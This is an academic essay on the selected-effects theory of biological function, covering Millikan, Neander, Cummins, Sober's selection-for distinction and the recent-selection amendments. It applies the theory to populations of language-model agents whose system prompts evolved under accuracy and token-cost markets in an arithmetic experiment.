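# Selected-Effects Functions in Evolving Populations of AI Agents

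## Functions, purposes and populations of AI agents

The selected-effects theory of biological function holds that a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait still exists. Philosophers also call such functions etiological, meaning that they depend on how the trait came about. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the theory in the 1980s with organisms in mind, but its definition of function does not mention cells or genes. In 2026 researchers ran experiments in which AI agents built on language models varied, left altered copies of themselves and disappeared. Whether such agents thereby acquire functions, and whose functions these would be, depends on how one defines a function.

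### What a theory of function has to do

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. A healthy heart does both at every beat, yet physiologists call pumping its function and treat the sound as a by-product. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson describes a patient whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a dangerous condition. The sound helps save the patient, and so helps explain why that heart is still beating, but hardly anyone would conclude that the function of hearts is to make noise.

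A theory of function should therefore distinguish functions from lucky or incidental effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists this as one of three demands that have become canonical in the debate, though not every philosopher accepts them. It gives the example of a nose supporting a pair of glasses, which is useful but accidental.

The theory should also explain why the trait is there. Saying what the heart is for seems to explain why animals have hearts. This is puzzling because effects come after their causes. As Garson points out, a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter anything, so it is unclear how its filtering could account for its presence. The theory should allow for malfunction too. In glomerulonephritis, the kidney's filters swell and the kidney fails to do its job. Calling this a failure presupposes a norm, a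 standard by which a thing can succeed or fail, and the norm must still apply to a kidney that doesn't meet it.

Larry Wright proposed a formula in 1973 that deals with the puzzle about explanation. The function of X is Z when

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z results from X's being there.

Pumping meets both clauses, but thumping meets only the second, since hearts do not exist because they thump. The "because" in the first clause refers to the past. Earlier hearts pumped, the animals that had them survived and bred, and so there are hearts now. Wright meant the formula to cover artifacts as well. For example, cars have windscreen wipers because wipers clear water and manufacturers know it. Twenty years later, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged in *Functions* that Wright's article had "decisively re-oriented" the debate. Wright's formula does not specify what kind of history the "because"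 refers to, whereas the selected-effects theory accepts only a history of selection.

Robert Cummins rejected the whole approach in *Functional Analysis* (1975), denying that the functions biologists talk about explain why anything is there. He imagined a stone fragment that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, where local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Cummins held that function talk in science explains how a larger system does what it does. We explain how an assembly line makes its product by citing what each worker or machine contributes, and that contribution is its function on the line. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. A part's causal-role function is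 what it now contributes to a capacity of the system containing it, whatever the part's history. Cummins accepted that even making a thumping sound could be a function of the heart. If some psychological disposition depended on that regular sound, it would not be odd to call the heart a noise-maker when explaining the disposition.

Cummins objected that the heart's pumping is causally irrelevant to its presence. The objection is fair when applied to the pumping of a present-day heart, but much weaker when applied to the pumping of ancestral hearts, which helped bring the present one about.

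The two approaches differ on whether a defective heart still has the function of pumping. Cummins wrote that if the function of something in a system is to pump, then it must be capable of pumping there. A heart with a hole in its septum may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it "simply lacks that function", so it has not failed to perform it. On the historical approach, the heart still has the function and is failing to perform it, because no injury today can alter what its ancestors did or why they left descendants. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, concluded that biology requires a normative notion of function and that a normative notion is not ahistorical.

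Of the two approaches, then, only the historical one promises a standard that still applies to a broken item, but a third approach promises one too. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define functions as regular contributions that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. A heart that pumps too slowly malfunctions because it does not make its contribution, and this explanation need not mention selection. For organisms, this account is a serious rival to the historical approach. It is less help with AI agents because it assumes that the system has goals by which to judge its parts, and whether an AI agent has any goals of its own is itself in dispute.

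### Intrinsic and derived purposes

In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues argued that calling the behaviour of an animal or a machine goal-directed means only that it shows "purpose controlled by feed-back". By that definition, a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room falls below twenty degrees and off when the room has warmed up is goal-directed in the same sense as a fox that shivers in the cold and pants in the heat.

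The thermostat and the fox still differ in where their standards come from. Twenty degrees is the right temperature for the thermostat only because somebody set the dial there. If somebody turns the dial to fifteen, a room at fifteen degrees counts as a success instead of a failure. Nobody set the fox's standard, and some body temperatures are too low for it whether or not anyone cares. The fox is usually said to have intrinsic purposes, which it has in its own right, while the thermostat has derived purposes, which it has only because of someone or something else. Correspondingly, an intrinsic norm is one that a thing does not owe to an outside user or maker.

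This way of speaking fits common sense, but it does not explain the fox's side of the contrast. A camera malfunctions when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do, and Garson asks what could take the manufacturer's place for a kidney. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, likewise argues that we can appeal to a designer's intent for artifacts but not for organisms. Usefulness alone cannot replace that intent. Some astronomers think that Jupiter's gravity has often shielded the Earth from impacts, but none of them supposes, except figuratively, that shielding the Earth is Jupiter's function.

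Defenders of the selected-effects theory appeal to past selection instead of a manufacturer's intention. Cummins himself allowed, in a footnote, that we may properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents, even though it cannot prevent them, because someone intended it to. A designer's intention and a history of selection are therefore both candidate sources of a standard that still applies when something breaks down, and an AI agent might have both. It is also less clear than it seems that the fox, or even its human observer, has intrinsic purposes. "Derived" can mean several things, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that human purposes are derived too, from evolution.

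### What an AI agent consists of

The agents are programs built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and continues it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training has adjusted. Ordinary software around the model supplies a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives with every task. The software may also keep a memory, made up of notes from earlier tasks that it feeds back in later ones, and it may give the model tools, such as web search or a means of running code. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (M, H), where M is a frozen model and H is the harness, the apparatus around it. In that scheme, evolution changes only the harness.

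Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used about the simplest agents possible in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. The agents solved arithmetic problems, twenty at a time. Each had a system prompt and a tool for submitting its answer, but no memory. All twenty ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts.

These parts do not all copy in the same way. Weights are stored in a file, which a computer copies exactly. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces by copying its own weight file does not evolve, because every copy is identical to the original. Evolution needs variation, which can come from further training or from a program that alters the weights at random. In Hintze's main experiments, a small language model writes out a text, its genome, which runs as a program that trains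 a new model and is also the text that the new model learns to write. An error in writing the genome can therefore pass to later generations.

Prompts are a simpler case. Pilgrim and colleagues had Claude rewrite a parent's prompt "with variation" and gave the result to a new agent. Stored memories are also text or data, so software can edit them or copy them in whole or in part, and an operator can add or remove tools without changing the model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches the heritable characteristics of organisms with "inherited model or agent configurations", a phrase broad enough to include weights, prompts and combinations of the two. We have to specify which of these was copied in each case, because only what passes from one agent to the next can have a history of selection.

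Keeping an agent running also requires less continuity than keeping a fox alive. Between tasks an agent typically does nothing, and its weights, prompt and memory sit in storage until some program sends the model another piece of text. Keeping the agent running means continuing to send the model text and paying for the computing. Shutting it down need not destroy anything, and the same files can start the same agent again next year. Hintze discusses an objection to calling language models alive that rests partly on the fact that they can be switched off and restarted without being alive or dead. In the arithmetic market, when an agent went bankrupt, only a short piece of text left the population, and the model it had used continued to run the other agents unchanged.

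### Natural selection and drift

For a process to count as natural selection it does not matter that the items are pieces of text. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

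- Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential success: members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin stressed how little natural selection requires. It doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on culturally instead of genetically. It also doesn't require competition for scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even in an excess of nutrient broth. Selection can also be strong among molecules that wouldn't normally be called organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules replicating in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. The original molecule and a resistant mutant both doubled every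 minute without an inhibitor, but when it was present the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

Pilgrim and colleagues set up their market to meet the same conditions. The prompts varied, new prompts descended from old ones, and rewritten copies of the more profitable agents replaced those whose balance fell below zero. A population of identical weight files, by contrast, would have perfect heredity but no variation, so selection could not occur.

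Populations also change without selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. Someone who draws a large number of balls blindfolded will get the colours in roughly the proportions of the urn, but a small handful may have quite different proportions. If this is repeated over generations, a small population will lose some colours by chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a similar process as a control, in which no prompt had an advantage. In each round they removed two of the twenty agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 founding lineages survived, a lineage being a chain of items each copied from the one before.

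The control runs suggest that copying itself can also produce changes that look like the result of selection. In these runs, the agents' accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewriting prompts tends to make their working more elaborate. Biologists usually classify such effects of copying as mutation and reserve "drift" for chance sampling. Hintze uses the word more broadly, to include the build-up of copying errors in text that is not under selection. The broader usage suits AI agents because they are often copied by a language model, which has its own biases. In this sense, drift is change in a lineage or population due to chance or copying errors rather than selection. A trait that is present only because of drift has no selected-effects function, even if it is useful.

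AI agents can thus meet Lewontin's conditions, at least in laboratory experiments where researchers write the rules. If open competition selected the agents instead, and no designer controlled which ones lasted and which were copied, would they have functions of their own, as hearts do, or only derived ones, as thermostats do? And if Dennett is right that human purposes are themselves derived from evolution, is there still a difference between having a function of one's own and having a derived one?

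## The selected-effects theory of Millikan and Neander

Whether an evolved AI agent could have a function of its own depends on what the selected-effects theory requires for having a function. Millikan and Neander both base a trait's function on what its predecessors did, but they describe those predecessors differently and disagree about what a definition of function should achieve.

### Millikan's direct proper functions

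Millikan spent two chapters of a 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, defining what she called proper functions. By "proper" she meant a thing's own, as in "property", and not correct or good. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gave a rough version. An item A has the direct proper function F when

(a) A is a reproduction of earlier items, such as a copy or a copy of a copy,
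(b) those earlier items actually did F, in part because they had the properties that A reproduces, and
(c) A exists because they did F.

Other items, such as tools, can have derived proper functions, which come from the function of whatever produced them.

*Meaning naturalised* (2019), a teaching handout on the book, explains what clause (a) means by a reproduction. The copy shares properties with the original, some law explains why it does, and the copy depends causally on the original. Two items from one production line are therefore copies of the prototype but not of each other. Items that resemble one another because of such copying form what Millikan called a reproductively established family. This definition does not cover hearts directly, because no heart is a copy of another. Parents pass on copies of genes, which spread partly because they built hearts. Millikan treats the hearts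 that such genes build as a higher-order family.

Clause (b) requires that earlier items actually performed the function. Ancestral hearts pumped blood because of their chambers and valves, which present hearts share. An ability that no earlier item exercised can't be a direct proper function, however useful it would be.

The "because" in clause (c) is an ordinary causal one, but Millikan acknowledges in *Biofunctions* (2021) that causation alone is too weak a condition. A lineage whose members help bring about later members is hard to distinguish from a stage in a cycle. Rain fills the rivers, the water evaporates and forms clouds, and it rains again, so rain helps to explain later rain, yet clouds have no purpose. Millikan therefore adds that the lineage must have survived because of a correlation between its distinctive traits and their effects. A correlation requires negative cases as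 well as positive ones, so there must have been competitors that lacked the trait and did worse. Hearts had such competitors, but there was never a rival kind of rain that died out because it failed to fill the rivers.

An item can meet these conditions for several effects at once. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which brings oxygen to the tissues, and each effect helped ancestral hearts by way of the next. Millikan concludes that no biological device has just one proper function.

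The definition also relies on Normal conditions, which Millikan capitalizes in her book to mark a technical sense. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford 2013) describes these as roughly the conditions one has to mention in a minimal, general explanation of how a thing has done its job in the past. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers flee. This has saved beavers when danger was nearby and the fleeing beavers had enough oxygen to swim, so both are Normal conditions for the slap to do its job.

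To find the Normal conditions for a mouse, Millikan argues, we have to look at the circumstances in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive. These need not be average conditions. She imagines someone throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. If "normal" meant average for mice, Amos would mainly be disposed to explode under normal conditions. Normal conditions need not be ideal either, since the ideal world for a mouse has no cats. A thing can therefore fail without being defective. For example, a system prompt that evolved with one language model and now runs on a quite different one may be outside its Normal conditions.

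### Neander's definition and the difference in aim

Neander defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes her full definition. The function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever earlier items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors and thereby caused selection of the genotype behind X. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own reproduction. This definition presupposes a way of sorting traits into types, which raises further difficulties.

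Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. According to the leading hypothesis, biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. If so, striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones because of this effect, and deterring flies is the function of the stripes. Millikan's definition assigns the stripes the same function, and the two definitions agree for most organs. The main dispute is about what sort of definition to look for.

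Neander offers a conceptual analysis of what biologists mean when they ascribe functions. A familiar objection is that William Harvey worked out the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so he can't have meant that hearts were selected for pumping. But Neander is analyzing what modern biologists mean, and they do know about selection, so Harvey's case shows at most that he had an earlier concept of function.

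Millikan does not need this defence, because she regards conceptual analysis as "a confused program" and offers a theoretical definition instead, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O. People identified water correctly long before anyone knew its composition, and physicians recognised consumption before they learned that most cases were tuberculosis. Similarly, Millikan claims that the organs, tools, words and customs to which we ascribe functions share a certain kind of history, whether or not speakers know it. She nevertheless praised Neander's defence of the historical approach, then still in manuscript, as brilliant.

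In *Biofunctions*, Millikan puts even less weight on ordinary usage. She presents her definition as a stipulation to be judged by its usefulness, and complains that commentators kept treating it as a right or wrong analysis of "THE notion of function". This makes her theory harder to refute with an imaginary case, but it also means she can't support it merely by pointing out that biologists use the word that way. Garson agrees with her but adds that a theoretical definition should still respect the main features of biological usage, including talk of malfunction.

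### Malfunction, rare success and vestigial traits

Both definitions let a broken item keep its function, so a deaf ear is still for hearing. Millikan thinks that accounts based on present abilities wrongly treat defective items as borderline members of their kind. A monograph may be a borderline book without being a defective one. Resemblance to working items doesn't determine an item's kind either. Driftwood can look like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle is still a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and doesn't work.

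A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though nearly all of them fail. Past successes help explain why sperm exist now, whereas the far more numerous failures left no descendants. Millikan makes the same point about mating displays, which may usually fail to attract a mate. An account that equated a trait's function with what it typically does would get these cases wrong.

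Millikan calls proper functions normative only in the sense that they set a standard from which a thing can depart, and she denies that the term is evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, for theorists of this kind, no claim about what ought to happen follows from a function alone. A biologist can therefore say that a parasite's hooks are malfunctioning without implying that anyone should repair them.

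Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix, a vestigial trait, as a relic of past selection. It housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, which helped our distant ancestors but no longer helps us. Reading is the opposite case, highly useful today but too recent for natural selection to have produced it. Reading is easy for the theory, because a useful effect with no history of selection is not a function. Vestigial traits are harder, because neither Millikan's definition nor Neander's limits how long ago the selection may have taken place. Taken literally, both definitions imply that an emu's wings are still for flying and that every living emu has wings that fail at their function. Biologists say instead that such wings have lost the function of flight.

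### Recent selection

In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed a remedy: a trait has the function F only if selection favored its earlier instances in the recent past because they did F. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, reports several reasons for the change besides vestigial traits. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. The original benefit of most traits is similarly obscure, and even if we knew it, it might not be what biologists now call the function.

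Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, also uses the amended approach to deal with vestigial traits. As Schwartz explains, Griffiths measures what counts as recent by the opportunity for change, not by a fixed number of years. The period must be long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, for a trait that contributed nothing to have begun to degenerate. By this measure, a few hours could count as a long time in a population that varies and copies itself quickly.

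Suppose a line in a system prompt tells agents to check every sum twice. The line spreads because checking prevents errors, and then the operator switches to a model that never makes those errors. On the original theory, the line keeps the function of preventing errors for as long as agents inherit it. On the amended theory, it loses that function once enough time has passed for prompts without the line to appear and do just as well. If the line stays because it has another benefit, such as helping customers trust the agents' answers, it acquires a new function. When the environment changes every few rounds of copying, the original theory would assign many functions that explain nothing about the present population.

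The amendment faces a problem because selection needs variation and, as Schwartz points out, a vital trait may not have varied recently. Selection can favour arrangements of genes that suppress the effects of mutations on such a trait, so that hardly any offspring lack it. Even when variants arise, they may disappear for an unrelated reason. Schwartz imagines a mutation that makes feathers worse both for flight and for keeping a chick warm. If the affected chicks die of cold before they can fly, recent selection has not favoured efficient flight. Something similar happened in experiments on mice without the gene Syk, which researchers expected to matter for immune cells. Most of the mice died during development or just after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels.

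If a trait's function had to be an effect for which it was recently selected, biologists could seldom be confident that a heart has the function of pumping. Schwartz therefore holds that, for a trait to have the function of doing F, selection must have favoured it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F must recently have helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Griffiths had earlier made a smaller concession by counting selection that would have occurred if the mutation rate had not been lower than expected.

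Schwartz's version seems better suited to software. Computers can copy text without error, so once every agent in a population has inherited the same useful line, there may be no variation left in it. It would be odd if the line lost its function just because the copying was reliable. On Schwartz's account, the line keeps its function as long as it remains useful, and the emu's wings still lose theirs.

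### Swampman and the first instance of a trait

A historical theory has the strange consequence that a thing without a history has no functions. Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by accident to form an exact double of you. Davidson described a similar double of himself, now known as Swampman, in 1987. The double's heart pumps and its friends notice nothing odd, but pumping is not the heart's function, because the double resembles you only by coincidence and is not a copy of anything. For the same reason, its scratching has no function when it scratches an itch.

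Many people find this incredible. Millikan replies that the double's heart is like fool's gold, which has deceived people who were competent with the word "gold". In the real world, she argues, nothing nearly as complex and well organised as a person has ever lacked the right kind of history. Looking purposeful is therefore as good a sign of function as red litmus paper is of acid, but neither sign is what the property consists in. She adds that the double falls under no norms, because nothing about its parts could count as defective.

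This reply depends on the analogy with chemistry, so it suits a theoretical definition better than a conceptual analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander answers that we are used to inferring functions from an appearance of design, and that habit misleads us into doing the same in an unrealistic case where the inference fails. David Papineau, who also defends historical theories, applies them to mental content. He regards them as claims about the actual world, so he thinks a merely possible Swampman cannot refute them. His critics have replied that some actual cases resemble Swampman.

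Software could supply such cases. An ordinary copy of an AI agent is not one of them, because copying connects it causally to the original and so to the original's history. But prompts are short, and a language model that rewrites them at random might happen to produce a sentence that another lineage has kept through fifty rounds of selection. The theory implies that only the inherited sentence has a function, though the two are identical and work equally well. Millikan's claim that the signs of purpose are infallible in our world is much less secure for a sentence than for a human body. Her definition still determines whether a given sentence has a function, but we would need the records of its history to find out.

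A trait's first appearance raises a similar problem in a realistic case. Suppose a mutation gives one animal slightly better night vision. The improvement helps the animal at once, but on the theory it has no function yet, because no earlier instance of the trait has done anything. Garson accepts that nothing in biology has a function until it has undergone some selection.

This is easier to accept if function statements explain why a trait persists rather than how it first arose, a view that Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, attributes to Neander among others. The first animal's better night vision is a lucky accident, not a result of anything the trait has done, though it may later be retained for its effects. Until then, it can have a causal-role function, since it contributes to the animal's capacity to find food, but no standard makes its failure a malfunction.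 When a language model rewrites the prompt at every copying, many traits in the population will be in this position at any given time.

### The objection that functions are causes

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that the whole approach gets the order of explanation wrong. Part of their criticism applies only to versions of the theory that count any reliably inherited effect as a function. On these versions, the redness of heart muscle would be as functional as pumping, and a sideways wisdom tooth would also be functional. They accept that versions requiring selection for an effect are different. Buller thinks the simpler formulations were probably only shorthand for the stricter one, and Millikan and Neander both speak of effects that helped to cause selection or survival.

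Their main criticism applies to every version of the theory. Natural selection, they say, does no physical work. Like a sieve, it only lets some things through and blocks others. Organisms must grow, stay alive and produce more offspring than will survive before there is anything to sieve. A heart is therefore useful before selection acts, and selection only preserves what is already useful. They also argue that if an effect is a function only because of an earlier selected effect, which was functional only because of a still earlier one, the explanation never reaches a starting point.

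A defender of the theory can grant most of this. Clause (b) of Millikan's definition already includes the work that García-Valdecasas and Deacon find missing, because it requires that earlier items actually did F. Ancestral hearts did physical work when they pumped, and that work affected which animals reproduced. Griffiths makes the connection explicit by defining a trait's proper functions as the ones that a causal-role analysis assigns to it when explaining the fitness of its ancestors. So even if selection is a passive sieve, what passes through it depends on what the items did.

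The regress arises only if an effect has to be a function before selection can favour it, and neither definition requires this. The first vessel that squeezed fluid through an animal's body need not have had a function. Its squeezing only had to help the animal leave descendants. Functions came later, with vessels that existed partly because earlier ones had squeezed.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also repeat the objection that such functions have no causal effect, since a fact about ancestors can't make a present heart beat. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant causal efficacy, but argues that they still play a significant part in explaining how bodies and brains work. A physiologist who explains how the human heart works describes a properly functioning heart and has to set aside hearts with holes in them. A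 historical fact can help identify the right description without exerting any force.

The rest of the objection concerns benefit. Natural selection can favour an effect only if it helps its bearer or the bearer's relatives, and one might reasonably think that this help is what matters about a function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose to define function by the work an organism does from moment to moment to maintain itself against decay and to reproduce. They think their account can accommodate malfunction, but leave its full defence for later. But a stopped heart does no such work, so something other than its present work must determine what it is failing to do. Their proposal would also exclude most AI agents, since these do no work to maintain themselves.

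### Life, genes and minds

Millikan's definition requires copying, effects and a causal link between the effects of earlier items and the existence of later ones, but it doesn't mention life. She designed it to cover tools, words and customs as well as organs, and says she meant the "biological" in the title of her 1984 book broadly or metaphorically. In *The Language*, Millikan (2014) adds that she used to call proper functions "biological functions" informally, but that this led to misunderstandings.

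Neander's definition was meant for physiology and refers to an organism, its ancestors and its genotype, so an AI agent cannot satisfy it as written. The reference to genes is easy to remove. Rama quotes a later version by the philosopher Marc Artiga, which in effect applies Lewontin's three conditions to a trait that does F and adds the requirement that F contribute causally to reproduction. This version does not specify what the individuals or the inherited material are made of. Garson also drops the requirement of reproduction, so lasting longer than one's rivals can be enough.

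Godfrey-Smith's amended definition is harder to apply to AI agents, because it requires functional items to be parts of "biologically real systems" and to have contributed to the fitness of those systems. He added this because some genes spread by sabotaging the sperm that carry their rivals, which does the organism no good, and few biologists would call the sabotage a function. The requirement that a part contribute to the success of the whole rules out the sabotage. One could keep that requirement for AI agents and ask whether a line in a prompt helped the agent that contained it, but this would extend the definition to systems that it does not mention.

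The theory allows minds to do the selecting. Mates choose one another and breeders choose livestock, and both kinds of selection can produce functions. Garson argues that once the selection has happened, the function depends on that history and not on what anyone now thinks or wants. At the start of the twentieth century, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot held that functions are selected effects and that selection includes intelligent design, as Garson (2020) recounts in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*. A trait of an AI agent can therefore satisfy Millikan's definition whether a researcher or open competition did the selecting, provided that the agent inherited the trait and that the trait's earlier effects help explain why it is still there.

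## Traits selected for and traits carried along

A trait can spread through a population without helping its bearers, because it comes attached to another trait that does help them. On the selected-effects theory, a trait has a function only if its own effects explain why it is still there, so applying the theory requires telling these two kinds of trait apart. In the standard terms, which the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced in 1984, there is "selection of" both traits but "selection for" only the one that helps.

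### Sober's toy

Sober (2010) describes the toy again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. The toy contains balls of three sizes, and disks with holes divide its interior into levels. The top disk has the largest holes and the lower disks have smaller ones. All the large balls are red, the medium balls yellow and the small balls green. If someone gathers the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top.

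The balls at the bottom are small and green, but they got there because they are small. Painting the balls different colors would not have changed which ones fell through. In Sober's terms, there is selection for smallness but only selection of greenness. By his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population of organisms if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of a trait requires only that the successful organisms have it.

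A trait has a function only if there was selection for it. Animals' hearts thumped as they pumped, so selection increased both traits, but only pumping kept the animals alive. A useless trait can accompany a useful one in several ways. In pleiotropy, one gene has two effects on the organism. In genetic linkage, two genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to pass to offspring together. Both have counterparts in AI agents that inherit a system prompt. One instruction may change an agent's behaviour in two ways, and two unrelated sentences in the same prompt will usually be copied together.

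Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the distinction in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if exactly the same organisms have two traits, natural selection cannot favour one trait and not the other, because it has no mind to single one out and there are no laws about selection for traits. Sober replies that "selection for" describes a causal relation, and that scientists separate causes from correlations all the time. An experimenter could muffle a heart's sound without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the sound, and see which animals did worse. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out one of two linked genes. The process these experiments reveal can be mindless even though running them takes a mind.

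Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that what a sieve selects for depends on its user. Someone sifting flour wants the small particles, and someone panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that he had to stipulate that the aim was to reach the bottom. Under the opposite stipulation, there would be selection for being large, but still none for any colour. In nature, what counts is survival and reproduction, so nobody has to stipulate an aim. In an artificial population, the rules for removal and copying determine what counts, whatever their designers hoped for.

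The toy is limited because its balls do not reproduce. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) instead proposes a computer game in which a blue ball makes two copies of itself in each generation and a red ball makes one. By the seventh generation, the screen holds 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. All the balls are the same size, so the game selects for colour and not for size, and it does so without removing any balls. To apply Sober's distinction to a population of agents, we therefore have to ask whether each trait helped agents to stay in the population or to leave copies.

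### Two markets for arithmetic

The experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026 is well suited to this question because its rules are simple. Each run had twenty agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same new problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, which started as rewritten versions of a two-sentence original. The original described the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and told it to submit its answer with a tool.

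An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. Two markets then treated it differently:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. The length of the answer made no difference.
- In the token market, an agent paid one unit for every token it wrote, a token being a word or part of a word. Wrong answers cost nothing.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software chose the parent of its replacement at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The agents were given no feedback on their answers and were not told the rules or that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either. The payment rule could therefore affect later prompts only by determining which agents disappeared and which ones left copies.

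The payoffs are easy to work out. In the accuracy market, an agent that makes errors at a rate *e* can expect its balance to change in each round by

100 − 500*e*.

An agent breaks even when its error rate *e* is 0.2, which is 80 per cent accuracy. The first agents were right only 37 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, an agent loses an average of 215 units per round and can expect to be bankrupt in about five rounds, whereas an agent with 94 per cent accuracy gains an average of 70. Luck also matters, because a wrong answer costs 400 units after the payment for submitting it, so three errors in a row will bankrupt any new agent.

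In the token market, the change for an agent that writes *t* tokens is

100 − *t*.

The first agents wrote an average of 309 tokens. At that rate an agent loses 209 units per round, and its starting balance runs out in the fifth round. An agent that writes 160 tokens loses 60 units per round and lasts until the seventeenth. To get through all 25 rounds, an agent has to average no more than 140 tokens.

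Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, alongside ten runs of their neutral control, in which removal and copying were random. The averages changed as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

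All four changes in the markets were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and neither change in the neutral condition was.

The evolved prompts are in plain English and differ clearly between the markets. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained phrases like "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step", while those in the token market contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". By the payoff formulas, the average agent from either market would go bankrupt in three rounds in the other. Token-market agents, which are right 10 per cent of the time, would lose 350 units per round under the accuracy rule, and accuracy-market agents, which write 443 tokens, would lose 343 under the token rule.

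### Brevity, inaccuracy and longer working

The token market selected for brevity. Writing fewer tokens slowed an agent's losses and made it more likely to be among the five most profitable, so brevity helped at both steps. Instructions to keep silent are still in the population partly because earlier versions kept answers short. If a rewritten prompt counts as a copy of its parent, this meets the theory's conditions, and the function of those instructions is to use few tokens.

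Inaccuracy was only carried along. The formula for the token market contains no term for errors, so two agents that wrote the same number of tokens did equally well even if one was always right and the other always wrong. Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average token use and its accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, and Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that it is a property of the model and not a product of selection. This case is closer to pleiotropy than to the toy, because the instruction to be silent both saves tokens and causes the errors, while a ball's small size does not make it green.

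A test like Sober's would separate the effects of brevity and inaccuracy, and only brevity would affect how well the agents did. If the agents had a calculator that took only a few tokens to use, silent agents would be accurate, but under the payment rule they would do just as well as silent agents that were wrong. Agents that wrote 300 tokens of nonsense and then gave a wrong answer would go bankrupt in about five rounds, as the first agents did.

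An instruction can therefore malfunction even when the agent gets the right answer. Suppose an agent inherits the instruction to be silent but writes out all its working and answers correctly. The instruction has failed to perform its function. If the agent instead submits a wrong answer at once, the instruction has performed its function, even though the operator of an arithmetic service presumably wanted correct answers.

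The accuracy market is less clear-cut. Selection favoured accuracy, since errors were the only thing that cost money, and final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The evidence that selection favoured longer working is weaker. Token use rose from 312 to 443, but it also rose in the neutral condition, to 383, and the final figures did not differ significantly (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). The rise may come from the rewriting itself. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only the other three of the four market changes to selection.

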